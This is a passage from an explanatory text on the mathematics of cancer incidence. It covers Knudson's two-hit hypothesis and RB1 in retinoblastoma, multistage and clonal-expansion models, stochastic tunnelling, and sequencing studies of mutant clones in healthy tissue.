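Knudson counted the tumours in carriers and found a good fit with an average of three. That average also predicts how many eyes the disease should affect. Three tumours spread at random over two eyes make 1.5 per eye, so the chance that one particular eye escapes is e⁻¹·⁵, or 22%, and the chance that it has at least one tumour is 78%. Then:

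- neither eye has a tumour in 0.22 × 0.22, or 5%, of carriers
- exactly one eye has a tumour in 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or 35%
- both eyes have tumours in 0.78 × 0.78, or 60%

So a single number accounts for the occasional carrier who never gets the disease, the carriers with one affected eye, and the majority with two. Among carriers who get tumours, 63% should have them in both eyes, which is close to the share in pooled family data, about 68%.

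The model fits less well for carriers who never develop a tumour. Cowell puts their share at about 10%, twice the prediction. An average of 2.3 tumours per carrier would match that figure, but only about half of affected carriers would then have bilateral disease. Raising the average to 3.3 would give the 68% with bilateral disease but leave fewer than 4% of carriers without a tumour. No single average matches both figures, which suggests that carriers differ in their risk. The family data also suggest this, since families with more unaffected carriers tend to have fewer bilateral cases.

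The Poisson fit shows that tumours arise at random and independently, but it does not show that each needs only one further hit, because two further hits per tumour would also give a Poisson distribution if they were rare. The evidence for one hit is the average number of tumours per carrier, which is three. A growing retina goes through roughly 10⁷ cell divisions, so three tumours mean about 3 × 10⁻⁷ hits per division. That is close to the mutation rate of a single gene in blood cells, about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per division. If each tumour needed two further hits at this rate, carriers would almost never get a tumour.

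### Two curves of age at diagnosis

Knudson's other evidence was the patients' age at diagnosis. He had too few patients to calculate incidence in the usual way, so he plotted *S*, the fraction of eventual cases not yet diagnosed at each age. He used a semi-log plot, with *S* on a logarithmic vertical axis and age in months on an ordinary horizontal axis.

If a child needs only one event to develop the cancer, and that event is equally likely in every month, the same proportion of the remaining children are diagnosed each month. The logarithm of *S* therefore falls in a straight line with age. If a child needs two events, the monthly chance of the second grows in proportion to age, as in Nordling's argument. The logarithm of *S* then falls with the square of age, so the line curves downwards.

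The bilateral cases followed a straight line and the unilateral cases a curve. *Dynamics of Cancer* (Frank, 2007), a book on the mathematics of cancer rates, gives Knudson's equations as log *S* = −*t*/30 for bilateral cases and log *S* = −4 × 10⁻⁵ × *t*² for unilateral ones, with *t* in months. The second constant looks like a misprint. With base-10 logarithms, it would leave 72% of unilateral cases undiagnosed at the age of five, but the review *Molecular Biological Research on the Pathogenic Mechanism of Retinoblastoma* reports that these tumours are usually found by about 24 months. The table uses a constant ten times larger, which gives a sensible curve.

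| Age | Bilateral cases not yet diagnosed | Unilateral cases not yet diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 88% |
| 2 years | 16% | 59% |
| 3 years | 6% | 30% |
| 4 years | 3% | 12% |

Doctors diagnose 60% of the remaining bilateral cases each year. For unilateral cases, that share rises from 12% in the first year to 60% in the fourth.

The unilateral group was not pure, since 10 to 15% of these children were carriers who needed only one more hit. Knudson's 1971 argument also ignored the growth of the retina, as Frank points out. Herbert Hethcote and Knudson repaired this in 1978 with a model in which a few precursor cells, about ten, multiply through some 10⁷ divisions, and each division carries a small risk of a hit. For children who inherit no hit, the expected number of tumours is

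*μ* × *ν* × *a* × (ln(*a*/*b*) − 1)

where *ν* is the chance of the first hit per division, *μ* the chance of the second, *a* the number of divisions and *b* the number of precursor cells. The logarithm is there because a first hit early in development leaves many descendants, any of which can get the second.

The model can be checked against the frequency of the disease. Three tumours per carrier in 10⁷ divisions give *μ* = 3 × 10⁻⁷. The first hit can occur in either of two copies of a gene, so *ν* should be about twice as large. If *a*/*b* is a million, the bracket is 12.8, and the expected number of sporadic cases is 2.3 per 100,000 children. The actual number is about 3. The model's inputs are known only to within a factor of a few, but it uses the number of tumours in carriers to predict roughly the right number of cases in everybody else.

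### From two hits to two copies of one gene

None of this statistical evidence identified what the hits damaged. *The RB1 Story* (Berry, Polski and colleagues, 2019), co-written by several of the researchers involved, reports that David Comings proposed in 1973 that the two hits were the loss of both copies of the same gene. The idea was surprising because many researchers then expected cancer genes to act by being switched on. It also explained how the disease could pass from parent to child as if one faulty copy were enough, even though the healthy copy in a cell has to fail too.

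Knudson predicted in 1978 that a cell could lose its healthy copy in four ways:

- a small mutation in the gene itself
- the deletion of a stretch of chromosome
- the loss of the whole chromosome
- an exchange of material between the two matching chromosomes, which can leave a daughter cell with two faulty copies

To look for these events, researchers had to know where the gene was. A few children with retinoblastoma were missing a piece of chromosome 13 in all their cells, and by 1976 researchers had compared these children and narrowed the location to band 13q14. The same band contains the gene for esterase D, an easily measured enzyme that comes in two forms. In the families studied, the enzyme's form and the disease were always inherited together, so the two genes had to be close together on the chromosome.

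Roseline Godbout and colleagues (1983) then used the enzyme as a marker in six patients whose normal cells made both forms of esterase D. In four of them, the tumour made only one form, so the tumour cells had lost at least part of one chromosome 13. The same year, William Benedict and colleagues described a child whose normal cells had half the usual amount of the enzyme and whose tumour had none. The tumour cells contained only one chromosome 13, the one with the deletion.

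Webster Cavenee and colleagues (1983) made the test more general by using places on the chromosome where people's DNA commonly varies. If a patient's blood cells have two versions of such a place and the tumour has only one, the tumour has lost the other. Knudson said in a 1989 lecture that large-scale losses of this kind account for at least half of retinoblastomas. In one tumour, Cavenee's team showed that matching chromosomes had exchanged DNA, the first demonstration of this in human body cells.

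In 1986 Thaddeus Dryja and colleagues found a fragment of chromosome 13 that was entirely missing from 2 of 37 tumours. Stephen Friend and colleagues used the surrounding DNA to isolate the gene, which was active in every normal tissue they tested but not in retinoblastomas. The gene, now called *RB1*, was the first tumour suppressor gene anyone had isolated. Its protein stops a cell from starting to copy its DNA, and a cell with no working copy of the gene keeps dividing. People who inherit a mutation in *RB1* often develop a bone cancer called osteosarcoma later in life, and many osteosarcomas in people with no inherited mutation have also lost the gene.

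Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma*, tested the two-hit hypothesis using cells from the urine of a boy with retinoblastoma in both eyes. They turned the cells into stem cells and grew these into miniature retinas. Retinas with only his inherited mutation formed no tumours. When the team also edited the healthy copy of *RB1*, tumour-like growths appeared from day 45. The experiment used only one patient's cells in a dish, but it isolated the effect of the second hit, which patient records cannot do.

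### What inheriting a hit does to the age curve

The same comparison works for cancers that need more than two hits. For someone born with the first of *k* hits, the multistage formula no longer includes *u₁*, the yearly chance of that hit. The power of age falls from *k* − 1 to *k* − 2, and the factorial becomes (*k* − 2)!. Dividing the carrier's incidence by the normal one gives

(*k* − 1) / (*u₁* × *t*)

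Inheriting a hit therefore lowers the log-log slope by one and, because *u₁* × *t* is small, multiplies the incidence by a large number. With six hits and a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year for each, a carrier's incidence is 5,000 times the normal figure at age 20, 2,500 times at 40 and 1,250 times at 80. The multiplier shrinks because a carrier's incidence rises 16-fold between 40 and 80, while everyone else's rises 32-fold. If the hits can come in any order, the multiplier is *k* times smaller, but the slope still falls by one.

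An inherited fault that speeds up mutation should instead raise incidence without changing the slope. If each of six hits came twice as fast, incidence would be 64 times as high at every age and the slope would stay at five. In principle, the age curve can therefore distinguish people who inherit one hit from people who acquire hits faster. The distinction breaks down when mutation is so fast that some hits are no longer rate-limiting, because the slope then falls too. Frank and his colleagues compared mice with four different faults in DNA repair. In all seven comparisons, the mice with the higher mutation rate got tumours earlier and their incidence curve had a lower slope.

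### Testing the rule on colon cancer

Retinoblastoma is an odd cancer to generalise from because it is confined to early childhood, so Frank (2005), in *Age-specific incidence of inherited versus sporadic cancers*, tested the rule on colon cancer. Ashley, who measured the slope for stomach cancer, had made a similar comparison in 1969, two years before Knudson's paper, and found that people with an inherited predisposition got colon cancer earlier, as the theory predicts. The carriers in Frank's test had familial adenomatous polyposis, which Armitage and Doll knew as polyposis coli. People with this condition inherit one faulty copy of a tumour suppressor gene called *APC* and almost always have several colon tumours by middle age.

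Frank used the inverse ratio, sporadic incidence divided by inherited incidence, which should be about *u* × *t* / (*k* − 1). He assumed one mutation per million divisions for a given gene, about 50 stem-cell divisions a year, and four to seven hits. These values make the ratio roughly 10⁻⁵ × *t*, or 2 to 4 per 10,000 between the ages of 20 and 40.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sporadic incidence as a share of inherited, ages 20 to 40 | 2 to 4 per 10,000 | 2 to 6 per 10,000 |
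| Rise in that share over those years | 2-fold | about 3-fold |
| Difference in log-log slope | 1 | 1.5 |

The agreement on size is less impressive than it looks, because Frank's own survey of measured mutation rates in yeast runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per gene per division, and other reasonable inputs would have moved the prediction tenfold in either direction. The difference in slope is a better test because the mutation rate cancels out of it. A difference of 1.5 clearly shows that carriers start with fewer steps left, but it lies halfway between one step and two, and the ages behind it span only a factor of two.

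Frank ran the same test on newer retinoblastoma data. Here the ratio should equal the fraction of retinal cells that already have a first hit, which is the mutation rate times the number of divisions since conception. The observed ratio was of the expected size and roughly doubled between the first and third years of life. The difference in slope was about 0.5 when he measured age from birth and close to 1 when he measured it from conception. Conception makes more sense as a starting point, since cells can mutate from then on, but the result is fragile because it depends so much on whether the nine months before birth are counted.

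### Does the two-hit model predict the right number of cases?

Because Knudson's two curves both start at 100%, they show when cases appear but not how many there are. Toki, Yonekura and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes*, argue that the model fails when the number of cases is also considered. In their version, the retina grows to a million cells before birth, nearly all hits happen during that growth, and a tumour then takes about a year to become noticeable. This version fits the bilateral cases, but it predicts only about a tenth as many unilateral cases as are observed, and at the wrong ages.

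The shortage seems to come from how they set the mutation rate. They chose a rate at which a carrier's eye ends up with an average of 0.89 doubly hit cells, and treated this as an 89% chance of a tumour. But that average includes all the descendants of each doubly hit cell, so a few eyes with an early second hit raise it a lot. At their rate, separate second hits average only about 0.07 per eye, so about 93% of carriers' eyes would have no tumour. Shonkwiler, Mistretta and Varma, in *A Growth and Division Model for Retinoblastoma*, counted hits instead of cells. They needed a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per division to match the data on carriers, and that rate predicts 40 sporadic cases per million children, compared with about 30 observed.

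The objection about ages is harder to answer. If retinal cells stop dividing before birth, both hereditary and sporadic tumours must begin before birth, and the later diagnosis of sporadic tumours needs another explanation. Part of the reason may be that a carrier has several tumours, and the fastest-growing one determines the age at diagnosis. Toki and colleagues propose instead that in sporadic cases the second hit usually comes after birth, at a higher rate, and that the body removes some of the doubly hit cells. Frank describes retinal cells as dividing until about the age of five, in which case hits after birth need no special mechanism. Knudson's plot does not show when the cells stop dividing, so answering that question requires anatomical evidence.

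The 2025 model still has two hits. But if the delay before diagnosis shapes the bilateral curve as much as Toki and colleagues think, the straight line is weak evidence for a single remaining event. The main evidence for two hits would then be the number of tumours per carrier and the state of *RB1* in the tumours.

### Cases where one copy, or two hits, may not be the whole story

A rare, aggressive form of unilateral retinoblastoma has two normal copies of *RB1* but many extra copies of *MYCN*, a gene that promotes growth. Berry and colleagues describe it as a one-hit tumour. *Phosphorylation of pRb*, which examined 245 unilateral cases, offers a way to reconcile it with other retinoblastomas by suggesting that its *RB1* protein is present but inactivated by chemical tags. Under either interpretation, retinoblastoma usually arises through the loss of both copies of *RB1*, but it can also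 arise without that loss.

Some mutations may also act through a single copy. *Analysis of pathogenic variants in retinoblastoma reveals a potential gain of function* reports experiments in which researchers took cells that lacked *RB1* and added altered versions of the gene found in patients. One of these, pR552*, made the cells multiply and migrate more, even when they also had the normal version. In a family with this mutation, every carrier developed the disease. The mutation may well be unusually dangerous, but it cannot be sufficient by itself, because every retinal cell of a carrier has it and tumours form in only a few spots.

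Losing one copy can still have milder effects. In Li and colleagues' miniature retinas, one faulty copy of *RB1* changed the activity of many genes without producing a tumour. For some other tumour suppressor genes, the effect is larger. ecancer's *1966 continuum model for tumour suppression* describes cancers that had consistently lost one copy of a gene while the other copy appeared unchanged. The first hit to those genes already gives the cell some advantage, so the two-hit model is too simple for them.

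Some researchers think that two hits, the loss of both copies of *RB1*, produce only a benign growth called a retinoma, and that malignancy requires further changes. Li and colleagues found retinoma-like cells mixed in with the tumours in their dishes. The age curves do not rule out further changes, because a change that follows quickly is not a rate-limiting step.

Knudson did not think two hits were enough to cause carcinomas, the cancers of linings and glands that make up most adult cancer. He suggested that two hits may explain the benign growths from which some carcinomas develop. In familial adenomatous polyposis, a second hit to *APC* produces a polyp, and a carrier can have hundreds of polyps by early adulthood. Only a few become cancers, usually many years later and after other genetic changes.

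## How do growing clones of half-altered cells change the odds?

A polyp is a clone of cells that already have some of the hits needed for cancer, and any of those cells can get the next one. In the seven-hit formula, a cell passes on its hits but its line of descendants never grows. This omission matters a great deal when hits are rare.

Suppose a tissue has 100 million stem cells, each with a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of getting a particular hit. Ten cells a year get a first hit, so a 60-year-old has 600 half-altered cells (cells with some but not all of the hits). If cancer needs only one more hit, at the same rate, those 600 cells lead to 6 cases a year per 100,000 people of that age. If it needs two more, there is roughly one case a year among five billion 60-year-olds. One cell almost never gets several rare hits unless the cells with the first hit multiply.

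### The two-stage model of 1957

Three years after their multistage paper, Armitage and Doll worked out what happens if half-altered cells multiply. They were uneasy that no experiment suggested more than two stages. Stransky and de Souza (2013), in *Modeling tumor evolutionary dynamics*, credit Berenblum and Shubik with proposing a two-stage model in 1949, after their experiments supported separate stages of tumour initiation and promotion. In 1955 Platt suggested that a carcinogen might first change a cell so that its descendants multiply faster than their neighbours. Armitage and Doll made this change the first hit in their model, and a second hit in any cell of the growing clone produces the cancer.

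The incidence follows in a few steps:

- First hits start *N* × *μ₁* new clones a year, where *N* is the number of normal cells and *μ₁* the yearly chance of a first hit.
- A clone that started at age *s* has eᵍ⁽ᵗ⁻ˢ⁾ cells at age *t*, where *g* is its net growth rate.
- Each of those cells gets the second hit with a yearly chance of *μ₂*.
- Adding up the clones that started at every age from birth to *t* gives

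*I* ≈ *N* × *μ₁* × *μ₂* × (eᵍᵗ − 1) / *g*

When *g* is close to zero, the last factor is simply *t*, and the formula is the ordinary one for two hits.

If the clones in the example grow by 10% a year, they double in size about every seven years. At this slow rate, a clone that started at birth has only about 400 cells at age 60. But all the clones together have about 40,000 cells instead of 600, which raises incidence 67-fold, from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻³ a year.

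| Age | Cases per 100,000 a year, no growth | Cases per 100,000 a year, 10% growth | Log-log slope with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 4 | 54 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 6 | 402 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 8 | 2,980 | 8.0 |

Without growth, the slope is 1 at every age. With growth, it is close to *g* × *t*, so at age 60 it is about 6. Under the multistage formula, a slope of 6 would imply seven hits, although only two have happened.

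On a log-log plot, though, the growth curve gets steeper with age, so it is not a power law. Its average slope between ages 25 and 75 is 4.6. Armitage and Doll got closer to a straight line by using slightly faster growth and a full formula that limits incidence. The formula counts each clone only until its first cancer, so incidence can never exceed the rate at which new clones start. This limit bends the curve down in old age. Their best curves had slopes of 5.5 to 6 over the steepest part.

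Armitage and Doll fitted the two-stage theory's curves by eye to death rates from cancers of the stomach, intestine, rectum and pancreas in both sexes. The growth rates that fitted were all between 0.11 and 0.15 a year, averaging 0.13, so the clones would double about every five years. The curves fitted no worse than straight lines, but this didn't prove the two-stage theory, and Armitage and Doll did not think it did.

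### Growth matters more than mutation

In the example, raising both hit rates by 20% raises incidence at age 60 by 44%, while raising the growth rate by 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12, nearly triples it. Stransky and de Souza describe a similar result in a model of benign colon tumours turning into cancers. The waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the growth advantage of each driver mutation, but depends only logarithmically on the mutation rate and the number of cells. Chu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation Order and Selection Shape Intratumor Heterogeneity in Tumor Evolution*, add that the order of the drivers matters, because a strong driver that comes first enlarges the half-altered clone, so more of its cells can independently become cancerous.

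Early clones also contribute far more half-altered cells than late ones. In the example, about 87% of the 60-year-old's half-altered cells descend from first hits before age 20.

Changes in the clones' growth rates during life gave Armitage and Doll a new explanation for cancers that do not follow the sixth power of age. Deaths from cervical cancer rose from 93 per million women at ages 40 to 44 to 203 at ages 50 to 54, but only from 285 for women in their early sixties to 315 for those in their early seventies. If the clones depend on hormones, their growth advantage would shrink after menopause and death rates would rise more slowly. For prostate cancer, which rises unusually steeply with age, they supposed that the advantage increases from middle age.

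### Clones that die out by chance

A single altered cell can easily die before it divides, but the 1957 model has every clone growing smoothly from its first cell. In 1979 Suresh Moolgavkar and David Venzon built chance into the model, generalising Knudson's work on retinoblastoma. In the Moolgavkar–Venzon–Knudson model, also called the two-stage clonal expansion model, half-altered cells divide at rate *α*, die or mature at rate *β*, and get the second hit at rate *μ₂*. The net growth rate *g* is very nearly *α* − *β*. As long as cancer is rare, the average incidence is the same as in the formula above.

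The half-altered cells end up in fewer, larger clones than in the 1957 model. A new clone escapes extinction with a chance of about *g*/*α*. If the cells divide 10 times a year and die or mature at a rate of 9.9 a year, that chance is 1%. Of the 600 first hits in the example, about six would start a lasting clone, but each of those clones would be about 100 times as large as in the 1957 model. The exact formula, given in *Age Effects and Temporal Trends in HPV-Related and HPV-Unrelated Oral Cancer*, also lowers the ceiling to *N* × *μ₁* × *g*/*α*, the rate at which lasting clones start.

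Little (2010), in *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution*, reports that the model describes childhood cancers better than the 1957 version because it allows for the growth of normal tissue. The model's main weakness is that incidence data can determine only three combinations of its five parameters, so the same pattern of incidence by age could come from many cells with rare mutations or from fewer cells with more frequent ones.

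Measured mutation rates suggest that two hits are too few. A typical gene copy in blood stem cells mutates at about 40 times the rate in the example. At that rate, two hits and 10% growth would give a 60-year-old about six new cancers a year. Moolgavkar and Georg Luebeck found the same problem when they fitted models to colon cancer in the general population and in people with familial adenomatous polyposis. As Little recounts, models with five or six hits and no growth needed mutation rates at least 100 times too high, and the two-hit model with growth needed rates at least 100 times too low. Three hits with growth came closest to the measured rates.

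The two-hit model might still hold in the colon, because the lining constantly sheds cells, including many altered ones. A high mutation rate per cell could then look like a low rate for the tissue. But other data favour three hits. In uranium miners exposed to radon, a three-hit model fitted lung cancer deaths somewhat better than a two-hit one. The two-hit model also predicts that risk jumps almost as soon as an exposure changes, but risk rises gradually after radiation exposure.

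### Losing DNA repair

As a clone grows, more cells can acquire the next hit, and losing a DNA repair system makes each cell more likely to acquire it. Losing repair usually takes two hits of its own, one for each copy of a repair gene, so it is a likelier route to cancer only if enough other hits are still needed.

Suppose each hit has a lifetime chance of 1 in 1,000 in a line of stem cells, and losing DNA repair makes every later hit 100 times as likely (an illustrative figure). Losing repair takes two hits, which have a joint chance of one in a million and must come before the others. If cancer needs three other hits, the route through lost repair is about ten times less likely than the direct route, in which repair stays intact. If it needs four, the repair route is about seven times more likely, and if it needs five, nearly 500 times. People with Lynch syndrome inherit one faulty copy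 of a repair gene, so they need only one extra hit to lose repair, and the repair route is then about 250 times more likely even if cancer needs only three other hits. Clonal growth reduces this advantage because it speeds up the direct route too.

Many cancers have unstable genomes. According to Little, about 17% of colon cancers have lost mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors, so they gain and lose units in short repeated stretches of DNA. Most human cancers instead have chromosomal instability, meaning they gain or lose whole chromosomes or large pieces of them.

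Researchers disagree about whether instability comes early enough to start cancers. Lawrence Loeb argued that it does, and supporters pointed to a count of about 11,000 mutations per carcinoma cell. Ian Tomlinson and colleagues replied that ordinary mutation rates can account for the incidence of colon cancer, and that instability may be carried along in clones that grow for other reasons. Little and colleagues found that models with and without instability fit American data on colon cancer by age equally well. Another team built more biological information into similar models and found stronger evidence for instability.

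### A second hit before the first takes over

The growth formula assumes that the first hit gives its cell an advantage. Losing one copy of a tumour suppressor gene often gives no advantage, and the cell's descendants then spread or die out by luck. In a pool of *N* equally competitive stem cells, the chance that one cell's descendants eventually replace all the others is 1 in *N*.

The second hit can occur before cells with the first hit take over the tissue. In stochastic tunnelling, a lineage with one hit produces a cell with both, then dies out without ever taking over the tissue. Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells*, credit Natalia Komarova and colleagues with defining the process in 2003.

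A lineage with no advantage has about a 1 in *m* chance of lasting *m* generations. If it does, it has grown to about *m* cells and gone through about *m*² divisions. At a mutation rate of one in a million per division, a second hit becomes likely once *m*² reaches a million, which takes about 1,000 generations. About one first hit in 1,000 therefore leads to a second before its lineage disappears. The lineage's chance of taking over the pool is one in the number of cells, so tunnelling is about 100 times as likely as takeover in a pool of 100,000 cells, while takeover is about 100 times as likely as tunnelling in a pool of ten.

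Tunnelling also changes the age curve. Martin Nowak and colleagues calculated in 2004 that losing both copies of a tumour suppressor gene takes two rate-limiting steps in a small population of cells, one in an intermediate population and none in a large one. Two hits can therefore count as a single slow step, so the slope of the curve underestimates the number of hits. Clonal growth makes the curve steeper, which leads to an overestimate. The size of either error cannot be determined from the slope alone.

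The review *Cancer Evolution* argues that dividing a tissue into many small compartments, such as the pits of the colon, protects against cancer because driver mutations accumulate more slowly in small compartments than in large ones. A clone that fills one pit also has only a few stem cells in which the next hit can happen. Instability weakens this protection. In the colon pit model in *Patterns of Proliferative Activity in the Colonic Crypt Determine Crypt Stability*, chromosomal instability sped up the loss of the second copy of *APC* so much that tunnelling appeared, meaning that cells with both copies lost filled the column before unstable cells with one copy could.

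Tunnelling is even more likely when mutations come in bursts, because both hits are then more likely to occur before the intermediate lineage dies out. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* (Graser, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a steady mutation rate with bursts that have the same average rate. If all mutations happen in one-fiftieth of the time at 50 times the rate, a change that needs two hits becomes up to 50 times as frequent, and one that needs three up to 2,500 times. The gain is large only when cells have little chance of spreading with the first hit alone. In simulations, bursts gave 3.55 times as many two-hit changes when the first hit was harmful, but only 1.15 times as many when it was slightly helpful. In American data, tumours with many mutations from APOBEC enzymes, which edit DNA in bursts, had patterns consistent with more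 two-hit changes, although this is indirect evidence.

### Finding the clones in healthy tissue

For decades, researchers mostly inferred that half-altered clones existed, because ordinary sequencing misses a mutation that only a few cells in a sample share. In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) got around this by sequencing very small samples of skin very deeply. The team took 234 samples, each a few square millimetres or less, from eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people aged 55 to 73. To find driver mutations, the team compared DNA changes that alter a protein with changes that do not. The changes that do not alter a protein show how many mutations to expect by chance, so an excess of protein-altering changes means that the altered cells have outgrown their neighbours.

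Between 18% and 32% of the skin cells carried a driver mutation, at a density of about 140 drivers per square centimetre. Cells in one sample averaged about 21,000 mutations each, nearly twice the number that had seemed to be a sign of early instability in carcinoma cells. Sunlight had caused most of the skin mutations, so the comparison does not apply directly to the colon.

Cells in the oesophagus get no sunlight and have about a tenth as many mutations as cells in eyelid skin, but their mutant clones are larger and more widespread. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues sequenced 844 samples of normal oesophageal lining from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75 (*Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, 2018). They estimated that 17 square centimetres of lining contained about 3,900 driver mutations. In middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80% of cells had a mutation in *NOTCH1*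 and 2 to 37% had one in *TP53*, a tumour suppressor gene. In the three donors under 40, only 1 to 6% of cells had a *NOTCH1* mutation. The oesophagus has fewer mutations than skin but more drivers, which is good evidence that the number of half-altered cells in a tissue depends on clone growth as well as the supply of mutations.

These methods still missed the smallest clones. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, read both strands of single DNA molecules, which lets them detect a mutation even if only one cell has it, with fewer than five errors per billion DNA letters. They tested mouth swabs from 1,042 volunteers in a British twin study and blood from 371 of them. The swabs contained more than 62,000 driver mutations in 46 genes, and in older people 10 to 20% of mouth-lining cells carried a driver mutation. About 90% of the mutations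 were in fewer than 0.1% of the DNA molecules in their sample. The blood samples averaged 12 protein-altering mutations per person in 14 known driver genes.

The volunteers were 21 to 91 years old, so the team could also see how clones grow. In blood, both the largest clone and the total share of altered cells rose almost exponentially with age, as assumed in the two-stage model. In the mouth, the total rose roughly in a straight line, and the largest clone grew slowly or stopped growing.

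That is a serious problem for the two-stage explanation of the age curve, at least in the mouth. If clones quickly stop growing at a fixed size, the number of half-altered cells rises in proportion to age. Clones that stopped at 67 cells would give the same incidence at age 60 as the worked example, but with a log-log slope of 1 instead of 6. Such growth makes cancer more common without making incidence rise more steeply with age, so the steepness has to come from further hits or later rounds of growth.

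Some causes of cancer may work partly by enlarging clones. In the mouth, smokers had more *NOTCH1* clones than their extra mutations could explain, which suggests that smoking also helps these clones to spread. Alcohol added many mutations but fewer driver mutations than expected, because most fell in DNA that does not code for protein. These are correlations, and Lawson and colleagues say that the effects on growth need further study.

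### Why most of these clones never become cancer

The simplest reason most of these clones don't become cancer is that their cells have too few driver mutations. Using the same method for both, Martincorena and colleagues estimated 0.27 driver mutations per cell in normal eyelid skin and 2.7 per tumour in squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. If drivers fell on cells independently, about 3% of the normal cells would have two or more. They also found clones with two or three drivers, and the skin around them looked and worked normally.

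Clones also tend to stay small. In the eyelid, clones with a *TP53* mutation averaged 0.33 square millimetres, only about twice the 0.15 of clones whose mutations had no effect. In mice, such clones grow almost exponentially under ultraviolet light, so their growth in human skin must slow down early. Neighbouring cells may confine them, although nobody has established the mechanism. Lawson and colleagues consider the small size of clones in such linings a major barrier to cancer.

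Finally, the mutations that spread best are often not the ones that lead to cancer.

| | Normal cells with *NOTCH1* mutation | Cancers with *NOTCH1* mutation | Normal cells with *TP53* mutation | Cancers with *TP53* mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus, middle age and later | 12–80% | about 10% | 2–37% | over 90% |
| Mouth, ages 65–85 (cancers of the head and neck) | about 10% | 16% | about 3% | 69% |

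If *NOTCH1* clones cover half of an older person's oesophagus but account for a tenth of its cancers, a cell in one of them is about one-ninth as likely to become cancerous as a cell outside them. By contrast, if 10 to 30% of cells have a *TP53* mutation, those cells are some 20 to 80 times as likely as others to become cancerous. This range probably overstates the risk from an existing *TP53* clone, since some cancers may acquire the mutation late.

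Losing both copies of *NOTCH1* does not make an oesophageal cell cancerous. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* examined normal lining from six donors aged 43 to 78. Of 27 areas where the NOTCH1 protein was missing, 25 had mutations likely to have disabled both copies, the same double loss that starts a retinoblastoma. In the eyelid, the largest clones were among those with a mutation in *FGFR3*, a growth gene. The same mutations occur in about 40% of seborrhoeic keratoses, skin growths that are about 15 times as common as skin cancer and never become malignant.

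## How many hits does a cancer need?

Estimates for colorectal cancer range from three to more than ten. Armitage and Doll's slopes of about 5 imply six hits. *Only three driver gene mutations are required for the development of lung and colorectal cancers* (Tomasetti, Marchionni and colleagues, 2015) reached its estimate of three by comparing groups of people whose cells mutate at different rates. *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (Martincorena, Raine and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the average colorectal tumour contains more than ten driver mutations.

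Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. One count includes every driver mutation in the tumour, even those that arrived late or made little difference. Another includes only the smallest set of hits that turns a normal cell into a cancer cell. A third includes only the rate-limiting steps. A tumour could contain ten drivers, have needed only five of them to form, and have taken decades to appear because three were slow. Every rate-limiting step is also a required one, so estimates of six rate-limiting steps and three required mutations can both be right only if some of the six steps are not mutations.

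### What the slope can count

Under the 1954 formula, the number of slow hits is the log-log slope plus one. The slope for stomach cancer in Ashley's data was 5.83, which is not a whole number. He suggested that most people need seven changes, but a few are born with one of them and need only six more. Incidence is then the sum of a *t*⁶ term and a *t*⁵ term, which over adult ages looks like a straight line on a log-log plot, with a slope between 5 and 6.

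He also allowed for Fisher's idea that altered cells grow into clones. A clone grows with the square of time if it spreads over a surface, and with the cube if it forms a solid lump. This growth can account for two or three powers of age that would otherwise require extra hits, so the same exponent of 5.83 would mean four or five changes.

The curve's shape can still rule out some models. Ashley rejected the two-hit model with growing clones because it predicts a nearly straight line when the logarithm of the death rate is plotted against age, whereas his data curved. The model also required the first hit to have a yearly chance of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per cell, far below any plausible mutation rate. If both hits had a chance of one in a million, only 30,000 cells could be at risk, about three square millimetres of stomach lining.

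Research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) shows how easily a good fit can mislead. In 2014 Ammar Al-Chalabi and colleagues plotted ALS incidence against age on logarithmic scales, found a nearly straight line with a slope of about 5, and proposed that the disease takes several steps. The 1954 formula would put the number at six. *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* tested the same records against an exponential curve, which the formula cannot produce but which has just as many adjustable numbers. The comparison covered only ages below 60, because incidence stops accelerating after that.

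In the original data, 6,274 cases from five registers, the power law accounted for 97.9% of the variation and the exponential curve for 99.3%. A small difference is expected even if the exponential curve is correct, because a power law fitted to perfectly exponential data from ages 27 to 57 would still account for 98.9% of the variation. A formal comparison favoured the exponential curve by about 9 to 1 in the original data, and by 44 to 1 and 23,000 to 1 in two larger collections.

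The same test on Armitage and Doll's cancer data favoured the power law by about 26 to 1. This supports the multistage theory, but less than it seems to, because the test included only the five cancers that Armitage and Doll had already picked out as fitting the line. The team also fitted a family of curves in which a parameter value of 0 gives a power law and 1 gives an exponential. The fitted value was between 1.0 and 1.2 for ALS and 0.4 for cancer, which is closer to a power law than to an exponential but not exactly a power law.

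The ALS result does not rule out discrete hits in general. An exponential curve excludes the 1954 formula, but two hits with steadily growing clones also give a nearly exponential curve.

### A level risk in the second kidney

The slope also depends on how people differ from one another. In 2000, Julian Peto and Thomas Mack proposed that a susceptible woman's risk of breast cancer rises to a high level by a certain age, which differs between families, and then stops rising. They based this on the constant risk of breast cancer in patients' female relatives, and admitted that their proposal seemed inconsistent with the usual models of cancer.

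Yasui and Liu took up the proposal 25 years later, adding as evidence that the risk of cancer in the second kidney stays level after a cancer in the first. They also point to a similar pattern in English women treated for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts. Gurdeep Mannu and colleagues found that these women had a steady, high incidence of invasive breast cancer for 25 years, largely regardless of their age at first diagnosis.

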